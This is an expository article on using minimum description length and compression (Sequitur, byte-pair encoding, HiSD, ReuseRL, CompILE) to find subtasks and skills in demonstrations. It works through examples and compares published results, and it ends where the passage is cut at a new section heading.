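# Compression and minimum description length as criteria for choosing task decompositions

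## What does it mean to choose a task decomposition by description length?

A task decomposition divides a task into subtasks, which may be nested, and assigns each stretch of a performance to one of them. Researchers in robotics and machine learning look for such decompositions in demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from a performance of a task. A demonstration might record a person steering a robot arm to load a dishwasher, or a search program moving a character through a maze. The recording usually doesn't mark where one subtask ends and the next begins, so an algorithm that reuses parts of the performance in new tasks has to find these boundaries itself.

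To decompose a demonstration, an algorithm must segment it, which means placing boundaries that cut it into consecutive stretches, and decide which stretches are instances of the same skill. A skill is a reusable unit with a rule for acting and often a rule for stopping. Much of the literature on reinforcement learning (learning from reward) calls it an option. The skills the algorithm infers need not match the subtasks, which are the units of the demonstrator's own plan.

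A demonstration of twelve actions has eleven gaps, each of which may or may not be a boundary, so it can be segmented in 2,048 ways. A demonstration of a hundred actions can be segmented in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, not counting the choice of which segments share a skill. Joining the segments back together always reproduces the original recording, so choosing among segmentations requires a criterion other than faithfulness to the data.

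The minimum description length principle (MDL) provides a criterion for choosing a task decomposition. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed to have generated it, and proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. For demonstrations, this means encoding all of them using a dictionary of skills and choosing the dictionary that minimizes the combined length of the dictionary and the encoded demonstrations.

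### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to every message that a sender might want to send. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can read a run of codewords without commas between them. Short codewords are scarce under this rule: if one message has the codeword 0, all the others must begin with 1. The Kraft inequality makes the scarcity exact. Write L(x) for the length in bits of the codeword for x. Then the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all messages is at most 1, and any list of lengths that satisfies this belongs to some prefix code. Probabilities also sum to 1, so lengths and probabilities translate into each other:

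L(x) = −log₂ P(x)

A message with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a message with probability 1/8 takes three. The probabilities of independent messages multiply, so their code lengths add. Each of M equally probable messages takes log₂ M bits under what is called the uniform code. These lengths are rarely whole numbers, but rounding up adds less than one bit to an entire message, so theorists ignore it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, stresses that MDL uses only the code lengths, not the actual strings of 0s and 1s.

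Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing a probability distribution, whether or not anyone believes that the distribution produced the data. If it did, the matching code has a shorter expected length than any other.

The sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data. If they chose it afterwards, they could encode the observed sequence as the single digit 1, and the compression would mean nothing. A code fixed in advance is very unlikely to save many bits by luck. Grünwald shows by counting codewords that a code can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences by more than k bits, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is below one in a million.

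In its oldest form the MDL message is a two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of that hypothesis, and MDL selects the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace this construction to Rissanen's 1978 paper and call it the simplest universal code, meaning one that compresses every sequence almost as well as the best candidate for that sequence. When the data are demonstrations, H is the dictionary of skills. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to list which skills occur in what order and to correct any action that a skill predicts wrongly.

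### Keys, doors and gems

A small game shows how the sum works. The player has eight primitive actions, and a uniform code uses 3 bits for each. There are three subtasks: K (fetch a key), D (open a door) and G (collect a gem). Each is always the same string of four actions, which is a simplification, since in a real game the actions would depend on where the key is. The room holds several keys, doors and gems, so the player can do the subtasks in any order and repeat one. The eight demonstrations are the six orders of K, D and G, plus KKD and GDG. Together they contain 24 subtasks and 96 actions. The figures below leave out the bits needed to state lengths, such as how many actions each skill has or where a demonstration stops.

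Writing the demonstrations out action by action takes 96 × 3 = 288 bits and needs no dictionary beyond the list of actions. If each whole demonstration is a skill, the dictionary takes the same 288 bits, because every action still has to be written once, and each demonstration takes 3 more bits to identify which of the eight entries it is. The total is 288 + 24 = 312 bits, which is worse than no compression. If the skills are K, D and G, the dictionary holds twelve actions and takes 36 bits. Each of the 24 subtasks then takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for a total of about 74 bits.

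| Decomposition | Dictionary, L(H) | Demonstrations, L(D given H) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per action | 0 | 288 | 288 |
| Each subtask cut in half (six skills of two actions) | 36 | 124 | 160 |
| One skill per subtask (K, D, G) | 36 | 38 | 74 |
| One skill per demonstration | 288 | 24 | 312 |

The row with the half-subtasks shows that an unnecessary boundary increases the sum even when it falls in the same place every time, so the sum rules out more than the extremes. Cutting K, D and G in two leaves the dictionary the same length, since it contains the same twelve actions, but the list of skills doubles in length and each item on it now takes log₂ 6 bits.

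One skill per action and one skill per demonstration are degenerate decompositions: they reproduce the data and factor nothing out of them.

The exact totals depend on the coding rules. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same arithmetic to language-model agents that work through household and cooking tasks in text. It reduces each action to a label such as EXPLORE or TAKE and builds a dictionary of short strings of labels. The total is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, plus the number of segments times log₂ of the number of entries. The dictionary must always include every single label, so that any sequence can be written. If the key-door-gem dictionaries follow that rule, the three subtasks take about 143 bits, single actions 312 and whole demonstrations 344, so the subtasks still give the shortest description,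 but by a smaller margin. Xu and colleagues also prove that when the dictionary contains only single labels, the segmentation term is the length of the performance. Training an agent to minimize that term therefore encourages it to be brief but not to reuse anything.

The result depends more heavily on how many demonstrations there are. If there is only one, KDG, writing it out takes 36 bits, while the dictionary of three subtasks takes 36 bits plus nearly 5 for the list, so the shortest description contains no subtasks. With two demonstrations, the description with subtasks is already shorter, at about 46 bits against 72, and every further demonstration adds 36 bits to the plain transcript and fewer than 5 to the other. The player fetches a key and opens a door in the first demonstration just as much as in the eighth, but these subtasks shorten the description only when they repeat, and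 none repeats within KDG.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Many algorithms for finding skills maximise likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data. In the game, likelihood cannot distinguish the four decompositions in the table once the skill labels are known, because all four give the recorded actions a probability of 1. If the probability of the labels is also counted, only the third column matters, and one skill per demonstration is best at 24 bits. Using only the dictionary column favours the opposite extreme, one skill per action. The decomposition into K, D and G is best only when both columns are counted.

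In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave this reason for using compression, calling the likelihood objective "underspecified" and pointing to the same two degenerate solutions. The problem also occurred in practice. On demonstrations of a character collecting objects in a grid, two likelihood-trained models learned skills that lasted a single action. Both reconstructed the demonstrations, but roughly four in five of the boundaries they placed were spurious. The neural objective that Jiang and colleagues proposed instead penalises the code length of the skill labels and relies on trained networks' tendency towards simple solutions to keep the dictionary short. That reliance matters because, in the table above, a penalty on labels alone would still favour memorising.

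This problem is general in statistics. Grünwald's example is a string of n binary digits and the family of Markov chains, models in which the probability of the next digit depends on some number of preceding ones. A chain that uses the preceding n − 1 digits, and starts from exactly the digits observed, can give the last digit a probability of 1. It has memorised the string, as one skill per demonstration memorises the game. Grünwald and Roos explain that this happens whenever one scores a family of models by its best member, because adding members can only improve the best fit, so the largest family gets the best score. MDL instead scores each family by a single distribution. Since the probabilities of all possible data sets must sum to 1, a better fit to some of them requires a worse fit to others.

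The protection fails if the code for hypotheses may change with the amount of data. Grünwald shows that one could then choose, for each sample size n, a code that gives short descriptions to all the memorising chains, and the two-part method would reduce to maximum likelihood. The equivalent for skills would be to add whole demonstrations to the set of primitive actions after seeing them.

### The prior inside the code

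Because every code corresponds to a probability distribution, a code for dictionaries contains a prior over dictionaries, W(H) = 2^(−L(H)). Minimising the two-part length then means minimising

−log₂ W(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

which is the same as maximising W(H) × P(D | H). By Bayes' rule that product is proportional to the probability of the dictionary given the demonstrations. The shortest two-part description therefore picks out the most probable hypothesis under the prior that the code implies, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori or MAP hypothesis. In the game, each four-action skill in the dictionary takes 12 bits and so makes that dictionary 4,096 times less probable before any data arrive. After eight demonstrations the three-subtask dictionary is 238 bits ahead of the dictionary of whole demonstrations, or odds of 2²³⁸ to 1. Those odds are only as good as the prior, and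 the prior came from a decision to spend 3 bits per action.

Grünwald denies that MDL rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. He regards the preference for short descriptions as a strategy that works well on small samples even when the source of the data is very complicated, and he treats the implied priors as tools for getting short codes. That defence is adequate for prediction or compression. It helps less when the aim is to find out what a demonstrator was doing, because that question has a correct answer, and treating the shortest dictionary as the likely answer does assume that demonstrators tend to have plans that are short in the chosen code.

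The marginal likelihood is a different quantity, although it too is a code length. The two-part code uses the single best explanation of the data, whereas the marginal likelihood adds up the probabilities of all of them:

P(D) = Σ P(D | H) W(H), summed over every H

Suppose the game's dictionary has four entries of 2 bits each: K, D, G and a longer skill, KD, that fetches a key and opens a door. A reader can parse the demonstration KDG as K, D, G, which takes 6 bits and has probability 1/64, or as KD, G, which takes 4 bits and has probability 1/16. The two-part code uses the shorter parse, so its length is 4 bits. The marginal likelihood adds the two probabilities to get 5/64, or about 3.7 bits. A sum of probabilities is never smaller than its largest term, so with the same prior the marginal code is never longer than the two-part code, and it is strictly shorter whenever more than one explanation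 could have produced the data. Grünwald concludes that the Bayesian code is "in a sense superior". *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) gives the same result and classes the marginal likelihood as a one-part code.

A sum over explanations does not select one. In the example, it gives the parse KD, G a probability of 80% and K, D, G a probability of 20%, but a robot that has to store a skill needs a single parse. Grünwald makes a similar point about evolutionary trees, where a mixture of several different trees is almost impossible to interpret and biologists want a single tree. The two scores can also rank models differently, since a model with many middling explanations of the data may have a higher marginal likelihood than a model with one good explanation. A method that uses marginal likelihood to choose the number of skills therefore solves a slightly different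 problem from one that looks for the shortest single decomposition.

Real skills also have parameters that must be encoded, such as the speed and target angle of a reaching movement. Stating a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits, so the sender has to round. Finer rounding makes the dictionary longer and the corrections shorter. For well-behaved statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, Grünwald gives the best spacing between allowed values as about 1/√n for n data points, so each parameter takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits. A skill with many adjustable parameters must therefore be reused a good deal before it shortens the total description.

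### Regularity, intention and reference boundaries

K, D and G save 214 bits over the plain transcript. Had the player pressed buttons at random, the chance that a code fixed in advance would save more than 200 bits is below 2^(−200). The saving is therefore strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't rule out any other explanation. A string of actions may recur because it carries out a subtask, because a corridor allows only one way through, or because the controller needs two presses for every turn. Each of these statistical regularities shortens a description.

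Intended structure is narrower than regularity because it includes only the subtasks the demonstrator was pursuing, but wider because it also includes what they would have done had circumstances differed. If the door is already open, a player for whom opening it was a subtask will skip those four actions and carry on, while a player who memorized all eight performances button by button will press them anyway. The recordings of these two players are identical, so every code gives their demonstrations the same length. Only a demonstration in which the door is already open would distinguish them.

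Researchers testing a segmentation usually don't have the demonstrator's plan to compare it with, so they score it against reference boundaries, which they have chosen to treat as correct. Jiang and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations in which the character collects three objects in a set order. Their reference, which they called a natural decomposition, had one segment per object, covering the walk to it and the pickup. This was a reasonable reading of the task, since the instructions listed the objects one by one. But the demonstrations came from breadth-first search, which explores paths outward from the start until one reaches the goal. Nobody recorded a plan made of three subtasks, and it isn't obvious that the search used one. A high score therefore shows agreement with the researchers' account of the task. It also doesn't establish how useful a segmentation is, since one likelihood-trained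 model with a minimum skill length matched the boundaries poorly but still helped an agent learn new three-object tasks about as quickly as the compressed skills did.

MDL, as Rissanen understood it, does not guarantee that the chosen model matches anyone's intention. In Grünwald's account of that philosophy, there are only models and data. A model is a language for describing regularities, and noise is whatever the current model leaves uncompressed. The method does not assume that a true process generated the data. As a sanity check, though, Grünwald expects the method to find the true hypothesis, given enough data, if it is among the candidates. Two-part MDL with any fixed code passes this check for a wide variety of models, including Markov chains.

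That check is also the best reason to expect the shortest description to match what a demonstrator had in mind. Suppose people act by carrying out sequences of subtasks from a small repertoire, that repertoire is among the candidate dictionaries, and there are many varied demonstrations. Then the code that mirrors how the behaviour was produced is the shortest on average, and its advantage over the other candidates grows with more data. Xu and colleagues similarly assume that a dictionary of bounded size can cover each of an agent's successful performances in a bounded number of phrases. They prove that, with high probability, a dictionary that compresses a sample of successes will compress new successes from the same agent about as well, within a margin that narrows as the sample grows. Such a dictionary captures a lasting regularity in the agent's behaviour, but this doesn't establish that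 it matches the agent's plan.

The same argument also gives reasons to doubt that the shortest description matches the demonstrator's intention. The sanity check recovers a probability distribution over behaviour, and different plans can produce the same distribution. If the player always opens a door straight after fetching a key, a single merged skill gives a shorter description, whatever the player was thinking. A subtask that occurs only once in the data gives no repetition to factor out, however deliberate it was. A different vocabulary of actions also changes every figure in the table. Whether the shortest description matches intention depends on how often demonstrators' plans produce repetition that can be compressed, and how often corridors, controllers and habits produce just as much repetition where there was no subtask.

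## How do dictionaries and grammars find repeated units in demonstrations?

A person can score four decompositions of the key-door-gem game by hand, but real demonstrations allow too many possible dictionaries to score them all. Compression algorithms therefore build a dictionary piece by piece, and the order in which they add pieces affects which units they find.

An early version of the idea compressed policies instead of recordings. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Thrun and Schwartz (1994), in *Finding Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that learns several related tasks by reward and would normally store a separate policy for each. Their SKILLS algorithm looks for partial policies, defined on only some of the states, that several tasks can share. It minimises

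E = LOSS + η · DL

LOSS is the expected reward the agent gives up by following shared skills instead of taking the best action for each task, summed over states and tasks. DL is the number of actions that have to be written down: one for each state a skill covers, plus one for each task in each state where that task uses no skill. The weight η sets how much LOSS and DL count relative to each other.

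In their first experiment, an agent crossed three connected rooms from each corner to the opposite one, which made four tasks. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and η was 1.2. If two tasks share a skill in some state, one stored action replaces two and E falls by 1.2, so sharing is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 1.2 expected steps there across the two tasks. Given two skills to fill, the algorithm learned one that led to the left door and one that led to the right. Each stopped at its door, because the tasks sharing the skill required going in opposite directions beyond it. With six skills, the algorithm also learned to leave each corner.

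These are sensible units, and the boundaries fall where the tasks diverge. But Thrun and Schwartz reported that finding skills took up to ten times as long as finding near-optimal policies. SKILLS also couldn't represent a skill that recurs within one task, such as climbing a staircase several times. A demonstration contains no reward function for calculating LOSS, so the methods below look for repetition in the recording itself.

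### Sequitur

*Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences* (Nevill-Manning and Witten, 1997) describes Sequitur, an algorithm that turns a string of symbols into a grammar, or set of rewriting rules. Sequitur reads the string once from left to right and ensures that no pair of adjacent symbols appears more than once in the grammar and that every rule is used at least twice. If a pair repeats, Sequitur makes a rule for it and replaces both copies. If a rule is left with only one use, Sequitur deletes it and puts its contents back.

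Let a, b, c and d be actions, and let S stand for the whole demonstration, abcdbcabcd. Nevill-Manning and Witten use this string.

| Actions read so far | Grammar | What Sequitur did |
|---|---|---|
| abcdb | S → abcdb | No pair has repeated |
| abcdbc | S → aAdA, A → bc | bc repeated, so it became rule A |
| abcdbcabc | S → BdAB, A → bc, B → aA | A replaced the third bc, which made aA repeat, so aA became rule B |
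| abcdbcabcd | S → CAC, A → bc, C → aAd | Bd repeated and became rule C, which left B with one use, so C absorbed it |

The result is a two-level hierarchy. The demonstration consists of abcd, then bc, then abcd, and abcd itself contains bc.

Sequitur pursues short descriptions only indirectly. The final grammar has eight symbols on its right-hand sides instead of the original ten, but it uses six different symbols where the recording used four. Under a uniform code, each symbol therefore takes 2.58 bits instead of 2, so the grammar takes about 20.7 bits and the plain recording 20. This can happen because Sequitur makes a rule for a pair that has appeared twice, even though, by Nevill-Manning and Witten's count, doing so saves no symbols. The savings come later, when the rule is used again or absorbs another.

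The constraints can also produce a hierarchy where a demonstrator would see none. If a recording contains the same action sixteen times in a row, Sequitur makes rules for two, four and eight repetitions, each nested in the next. When run on the English Bible, it split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning", although the suffix is "ing".

Nevill-Manning and Witten point out that the output is not strictly a grammar, since its rules generate only the string they came from. The rules show how one performance can be assembled from repeated parts, but not what the performer would do in a different situation, such as finding a door already open.

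### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published as a data compression method in 1994, counts adjacent pairs of symbols across the whole collection and replaces the most frequent pair everywhere with a new symbol. It then recounts and repeats, stopping after a set number of merges or when no pair occurs more than once. Developers of language models use it to divide text into tokens.

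In abcdbcabcd, byte-pair encoding first replaces the most frequent pair, bc, which occurs three times, with X. This gives aXdXaXd, where aX and Xd both occur twice. Replacing the first of these with Y gives YdXYd, and replacing Yd with Z gives ZXZ. Sequitur reached the same top line, written there as CAC. But byte-pair encoding never deletes a unit, so its dictionary still contains Y, which is used only in Z.

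Because merges are permanent, an early one can prevent byte-pair encoding from finding the correct units. Suppose a robot has three subtasks, rpw, rtw and rlw, each of which begins by reaching out (r) and ends by withdrawing (w), with a press (p), a turn (t) or a pull (l) in between. Nine demonstrations each contain two subtasks and together cover every ordered pair, including each subtask followed by itself. Each pair of adjacent actions within a subtask, such as rp, occurs six times, but wr occurs nine times, because every demonstration has a withdrawal followed by a reach. Byte-pair encoding therefore merges wr first, which joins the end of one subtask to the start of the next.

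If byte-pair encoding then continues until no pair repeats, taking the earliest pair when there is a tie, it divides the demonstrations into six units: rpwr, rtwr, rlwr, pw, tw and lw. Even without the leftover intermediate entries, this takes about 88 bits by the arithmetic of the key-door-gem game, compared with 49 for the dictionary of three subtasks and 125 for writing out every action. Byte-pair encoding therefore compresses the data considerably but gets every boundary wrong.

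Finding the best dictionary of this kind is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of byte-pair encoding by Kozma and Voderholzer for this result. Greedy search is a reasonable response, but a wrong boundary may then come from the search rather than from the description-length criterion.

### Grammars of action

Lange and Faisal (2019), in *Semantic RL with Action Grammars*, treated an agent's sequence of actions as a sentence and ran Sequitur on it. They expanded each rule in the resulting grammar into a fixed string of actions, called a macro-action, and added these to the actions available to a learning agent. The agent could then choose one macro-action instead of making several decisions.

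One of their tests was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Five disks take 31 moves. There are six possible moves, here lettered a to f: peg 1 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 and 3 to 2. The shortest solution is then

bafbcdb afecf bafbcdb cfecd bafbcdb

with spaces added to show a repeated string of seven moves. From this solution Sequitur extracted four macro-actions: bafbcd, baf, ec and bc. Adding such macro-actions made learning faster and less variable, and those from the four-disk puzzle helped an agent learn the six-disk one. But none of the four is the seven-move string, although it occurs three times. By the time Sequitur read the second copy, it had already used the last b of the first copy to begin a new baf.

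A shorter grammar, with rules for bafbcdb and fec, reproduces the solution in 19 symbols, or 57 bits. Sequitur's four rules need 21 symbols and about 70 bits, and the plain list of moves takes 80 bits. The seven moves in bafbcdb also form a coherent routine that sets the two smallest disks aside, moves a larger disk from peg 1 to peg 3, and puts the two small disks on top of it.

Even so, the better grammar doesn't follow the textbook plan for the puzzle, which is to move the four smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the four back onto it. The largest disk moves once, in the middle of the second copy of the routine, so that copy crosses both of the plan's main boundaries. The grammar with this routine still gives a shorter description than the one Sequitur found. We can't tell from the recording whether a solver thought in terms of the plan, the routine or both.

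Lange and Faisal acknowledge that macro-actions are also less expressive than options, because they execute a fixed string and cannot respond to the state. The method is sensitive to noise, since a pair that happens to occur twice becomes a rule. Lange and Faisal discuss a variant, k-Sequitur, that makes a rule only after a pair has occurred k times. A higher k gives fewer rules and fits less noise, but someone has to choose k, and the method misses subtasks that occur fewer than k times.

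In 2024 Zheng, Cheng and colleagues applied byte-pair encoding, which language models use to compress text, to robot actions in PRISE. Motor commands are continuous and two reaches are never numerically identical, so any such method must convert movements into discrete codes before it can count pairs. The repetition it finds depends partly on which movements receive the same code.

### Compressing labels instead of actions

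HiSD, the system in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), first assigns a skill label to every frame of a recording and then runs Sequitur on the sequence of labels. It needs no record of the actions, so in principle it could work from ordinary video.

The first stage uses optimal transport, a way of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Here the collections are the n frames of a recording and K skill prototypes, where the user supplies K. A matrix C holds the cost of matching each frame to each prototype, and the algorithm looks for a table of soft assignments Γ that minimises

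⟨C, Γ⟩ + η · R(Γ) + λ · KL(skill use in Γ ‖ q)

The first term is the total matching cost. R penalises frequent label changes between frames. The last term discourages overall skill frequencies from deviating too far from a reference distribution q, but it doesn't require every skill to appear in every recording or fix the order of skills. Each frame then receives the label with the largest assignment.

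In the second stage, HiSD collapses each run of identical labels into one symbol, so forty frames of chopping wood become a single "wood". It then joins all the recordings into one string, with a separator between them that no rule may contain, and runs Sequitur on the string. The first stage has already set the lowest-level boundaries, so compression only groups the resulting segments.

Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on two games in which players gather materials and make tools. The first was Craftax, a two-dimensional game that they simplified so the whole map was visible. A planning program produced 500 demonstrations of each Craftax task. In the Stone Pickaxe tasks, the player collects wood, builds a table and makes a wooden pickaxe, then mines stone and makes a stone pickaxe. The Wood-Stone task requires two pieces of each material in any order, and the Mixed task has six different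 goals. In tasks marked "static", the order of the skills doesn't vary for a given goal. The Minecraft data were 500 episodes in which a pretrained agent collected two blocks of stone, often wandering or repeating itself. They labelled these episodes once with 44 detailed skills and once with 14 broader ones.

The reference boundaries came from changes in the player's inventory and from interaction logs. Harvey and colleagues call these labels algorithmic annotations, not universal truths. The baselines were CompILE, a neural model that learns segments, and OMPN, a neural network that learns a hierarchy. All three methods received K, which was all HiSD received. Both baselines also received the correct order of subtasks, and CompILE received the number of segments as well.

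The middle columns below show how much the predicted skills overlap with the reference segments. Overlap is the number of frames that a predicted and a reference skill share, divided by the number that either covers, averaged over skills. The last three columns count the different trees that each method produced for a task's 500 episodes. The "true labels" column comes from running the same modified Sequitur on the reference labels.

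| Task | HiSD overlap | OMPN overlap | CompILE overlap | Trees, true labels | Trees, HiSD | Trees, OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax Wood-Stone, random | 63% | 75% | 76% | 9 | 9 | 499 |
| Craftax Stone Pickaxe, static | 66% | 30% | 45% | 1 | 36 | 500 |
| Craftax Stone Pickaxe, random | 59% | 27% | 32% | 7 | 47 | 500 |
| Craftax Mixed, static | 62% | 49% | 56% | 5 | 13 | 391 |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 31% | 14% | 6% | 293 | 500 | 500 |
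| Minecraft, 14 skills | 38% | 14% | 6% | 151 | 500 | 500 |

HiSD has a large lead on the Stone Pickaxe tasks and in Minecraft. Both baselines beat it on Wood-Stone, the task with only two skills, and its lead over CompILE on the Mixed task is within the margin of error. When labels were matched episode by episode, the baselines labelled a larger share of frames correctly than HiSD on the Mixed task, and OMPN did so in Minecraft, though that measure gives more weight to the most common skills. Part of HiSD's advantage may come from tuning, because Harvey and colleagues searched wide ranges of settings for HiSD but narrower ones for the baselines, which they configured by hand for Minecraft because of the computation required.

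Sequitur matches only exact repeats, so labeling errors can add trees. In Stone Pickaxe Static, the seven steps always come in the same order, so the true labels produce the same string 500 times and Sequitur builds one tree. With HiSD's labels, it builds 36. If the first stage labels a few frames of chopping as "stone", the run "wood" becomes "wood, stone, wood", and a rule for the correct sequence no longer matches. Collapsing each run into one symbol makes this worse in one respect, because a brief mistake then counts as much as a long, correct segment.

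In Minecraft, each of the 500 episodes has a different tree, and with 44 skills the trees average 283 nodes, compared with 23 from the true labels. Harvey and colleagues attribute this to first-stage errors amplified by the environment's complexity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because even the true labels give 293 different trees, or 151 with the broader skills. The agent approached the task in many different ways, and an exact grammar represents each detour as new structure.

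A low count does not guarantee a good decomposition either. The single tree for Stone Pickaxe Static is flat, with all seven steps directly under one node. This is the degenerate decomposition that memorises, with one skill per demonstration, but it is also a sensible way to compress 500 identical strings. HiSD's trees for the same task are about twice as deep, and Harvey and colleagues describe an example as more informative because it reveals alternative orderings of the skills. But the order never varied in this task, so the alternatives, and the part of the hierarchy that represents them, must come from labelling errors.

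HiSD's hierarchy still helped an agent learn a new task, making a wooden pickaxe. The agent came close to the maximum reward after about 30,000 steps and learned faster than one that had only the individual skills. An agent with neither the hierarchy nor the skills failed. In Minecraft, an agent using the hierarchy collected a log in half of its attempts, while agents that used the true labels did so in every attempt.

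### Rewarding compressible behaviour

Sequitur doesn't calculate a description length, and neither does ordinary byte-pair encoding. Xu and colleagues add this calculation. Their method, ReuseRL, applies the two-part code to the strings of action labels from an agent's successful performances. In full, the score of a dictionary C is

(1/n) × [ Σⱼ (|pⱼ| log₂ K + log₂ L) + Σᵢ seg(sᵢ, C) log₂ |C| ]

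Here n is the number of successful performances, K the number of labels and |C| the number of dictionary entries. Each phrase pⱼ has a length of at most L = 4, and the first sum includes log₂ L bits to encode that length. In the second sum, seg(sᵢ, C) is the smallest number of phrases needed to reproduce performance sᵢ. The algorithm proposes merging frequent pairs, as in byte-pair encoding, but accepts a merge only if it lowers the total.

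This test prevents merges that save nothing, but the search is still greedy. In the reach-and-withdraw example, a dictionary of the five single actions gives a total of about 147 bits before dividing by n. Adding wr lowers the total to 145, so the algorithm accepts it. No further single merge lowers the total, so the search stops with wr as its only compound phrase. A dictionary with rpw, rtw and rlw would take 103 bits, but the search doesn't reach it because the first step towards it, such as adding rp, makes the description longer.

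Xu and colleagues compared their greedy search with exhaustive search on about 200 short random strings over five labels. When the dictionary had to keep every individual label, the greedy search's descriptions were within 0.14% of the shortest possible length, and it found 99% of the same compound phrases. Without that requirement, the optimum was 3.3% shorter, and the two dictionaries shared only 66% of their compound phrases. This is an easy test because random strings contain little structure for a greedy search to miss. The results also show that two dictionaries can compress data almost equally well but divide it differently, which matters more for finding subtasks than for compression.

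ReuseRL uses the dictionary to change how the agent behaves. During reinforcement learning, a successful performance earns its usual reward minus a penalty proportional to seg(s, C), the number of phrases needed to encode it. The algorithm then extracts a new dictionary from the new successes and repeats. Xu and colleagues compared ReuseRL with ordinary training and with a penalty on the number of steps. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

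| Training | Household tasks, unfamiliar settings | Cooking game | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Penalty on number of steps | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Penalty on number of phrases | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |

Most of the improvement on the household tasks comes from brevity. The last two rows for those tasks differ by 1.5 percentage points, or two of 134 scenes. The difference between the two penalties is clearer in the cooking game. Agents trained to be brief often cooked ingredients that came already cooked, and burned food accounted for 74% of their failures, compared with 3% for agents trained with the phrase penalty.

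The labels matter as much as the compression. When Xu and colleagues assigned the arithmetic actions to labels at random, the phrase penalty gave 75.2%, worse than the penalty on steps. People had written the rules that map actions to meaningful labels, so those labels contained some knowledge of the task before compression began.

Frequent patterns can also crowd out rare ones. ReuseRL normally extracts its dictionary from both the current batch and a stored pool of past successes. In the cooking game, four-fifths of the recipes were simple, and the pool filled with their routines. Without the pool, success on the hard recipes rose from 9.0% to 18.5%.

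Several phrases in the household dictionary read like subtasks, such as EXPLORE, TAKE, TRANSPORT, DELIVER. Training had rewarded the agent for behavior the dictionary could describe briefly, so these phrases are weaker evidence about the agent's plan than they would be if they came from a demonstration produced without that reward.

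## What does a description-length penalty add to a neural model that learns segments?

Sequitur and byte-pair encoding recognise a unit only when the same symbols recur in the same order. The moves needed to walk to a key change with the key's location, so neither method would treat two walks to keys in different places as one skill. A neural network can store the skill as a policy, which takes the current state and returns a probability for each action. A single policy can therefore cover every walk to a key. But the recording doesn't show which policy was active when, so the algorithm must infer the segment boundaries and skill labels while it is still learning the policies. These unobserved quantities are called latent variables, and a probabilistic model that explains data through them is a latent-variable model.

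### Inferring boundaries and skill codes

CompILE, one of the two baselines in the HiSD experiments, shows how such a model works. Kipf, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CompILE*, assume that a demonstration consists of M segments. Segment i ends at a boundary bᵢ and has a code zᵢ, which is one of a fixed set of labels. Given the recorded states s, the probability of the recorded actions a is

p(a | s) = Σ Πᵢ [ p(bᵢ | bᵢ₋₁) · p(zᵢ) · Πⱼ π(aⱼ | sⱼ, zᵢ) ]

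The products run over the M segments and over the steps j within each segment. The sum covers every way of placing the boundaries and assigning the labels. The policy π depends on the label, so each label stands for a different way of acting.

All labels have the same prior probability. The prior on boundaries is a Poisson distribution that favours segments of about three steps. Kipf and colleagues included it to avoid the two degenerate decompositions, so avoiding them depends on a preferred length that the researchers chose themselves, although they found that its exact value made little difference.

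Computing the whole sum would take a lot of computation, so a second network, the encoder, learns to predict the boundaries and labels. It processes the recording and assigns each time step a probability that the first segment ends there. It then computes a probability for each label from the steps before that boundary, and the policy for the chosen label has to reproduce the segment's actions. The encoder then masks that segment and repeats the process on the remainder, making M passes in all. During training, the probability of each boundary is spread over several steps, which lets the learning algorithm adjust the boundary gradually. After training, each boundary falls on a single step.

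In one test, a simulated arm with two joints touched three coloured spheres in a prescribed order. A hand-written controller produced the demonstrations. A boundary counted as correct only if it fell on exactly the right time step. The baseline in the first row places a boundary wherever a network gives the next action a low probability.

| Method | Boundaries placed exactly |
|---|---|
| Cutting at improbable actions | 24.8% |
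| CompILE, M = 3 (the correct number) | 62.0% |
| CompILE, M = 4 | 53.4% |
| CompILE, M = 5 | 29.8% |
| CompILE, M = 3, harder boundaries in training | 40.9% |
| CompILE, M = 3, continuous codes instead of labels | 45.2% |
| CompILE, M = 3, true labels supplied in training | 99.5% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when M, the number of segments, was set two too high, though Kipf and colleagues describe the drop in performance from a wrong M as slight. A score that allows errors of one step fell less, from 78.9% to 65.6%. Researchers have to know how many subtasks each demonstration contains to supply the right M, and that is part of what they wanted to find out.

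When the network received the true labels in training, but not the boundaries, it placed nearly every boundary correctly. It could therefore represent the right segmentation, but training without labels produced others. Those segmentations depended on technical choices unrelated to the demonstrator, such as how soft the boundaries were.

### Models that choose the number of segments

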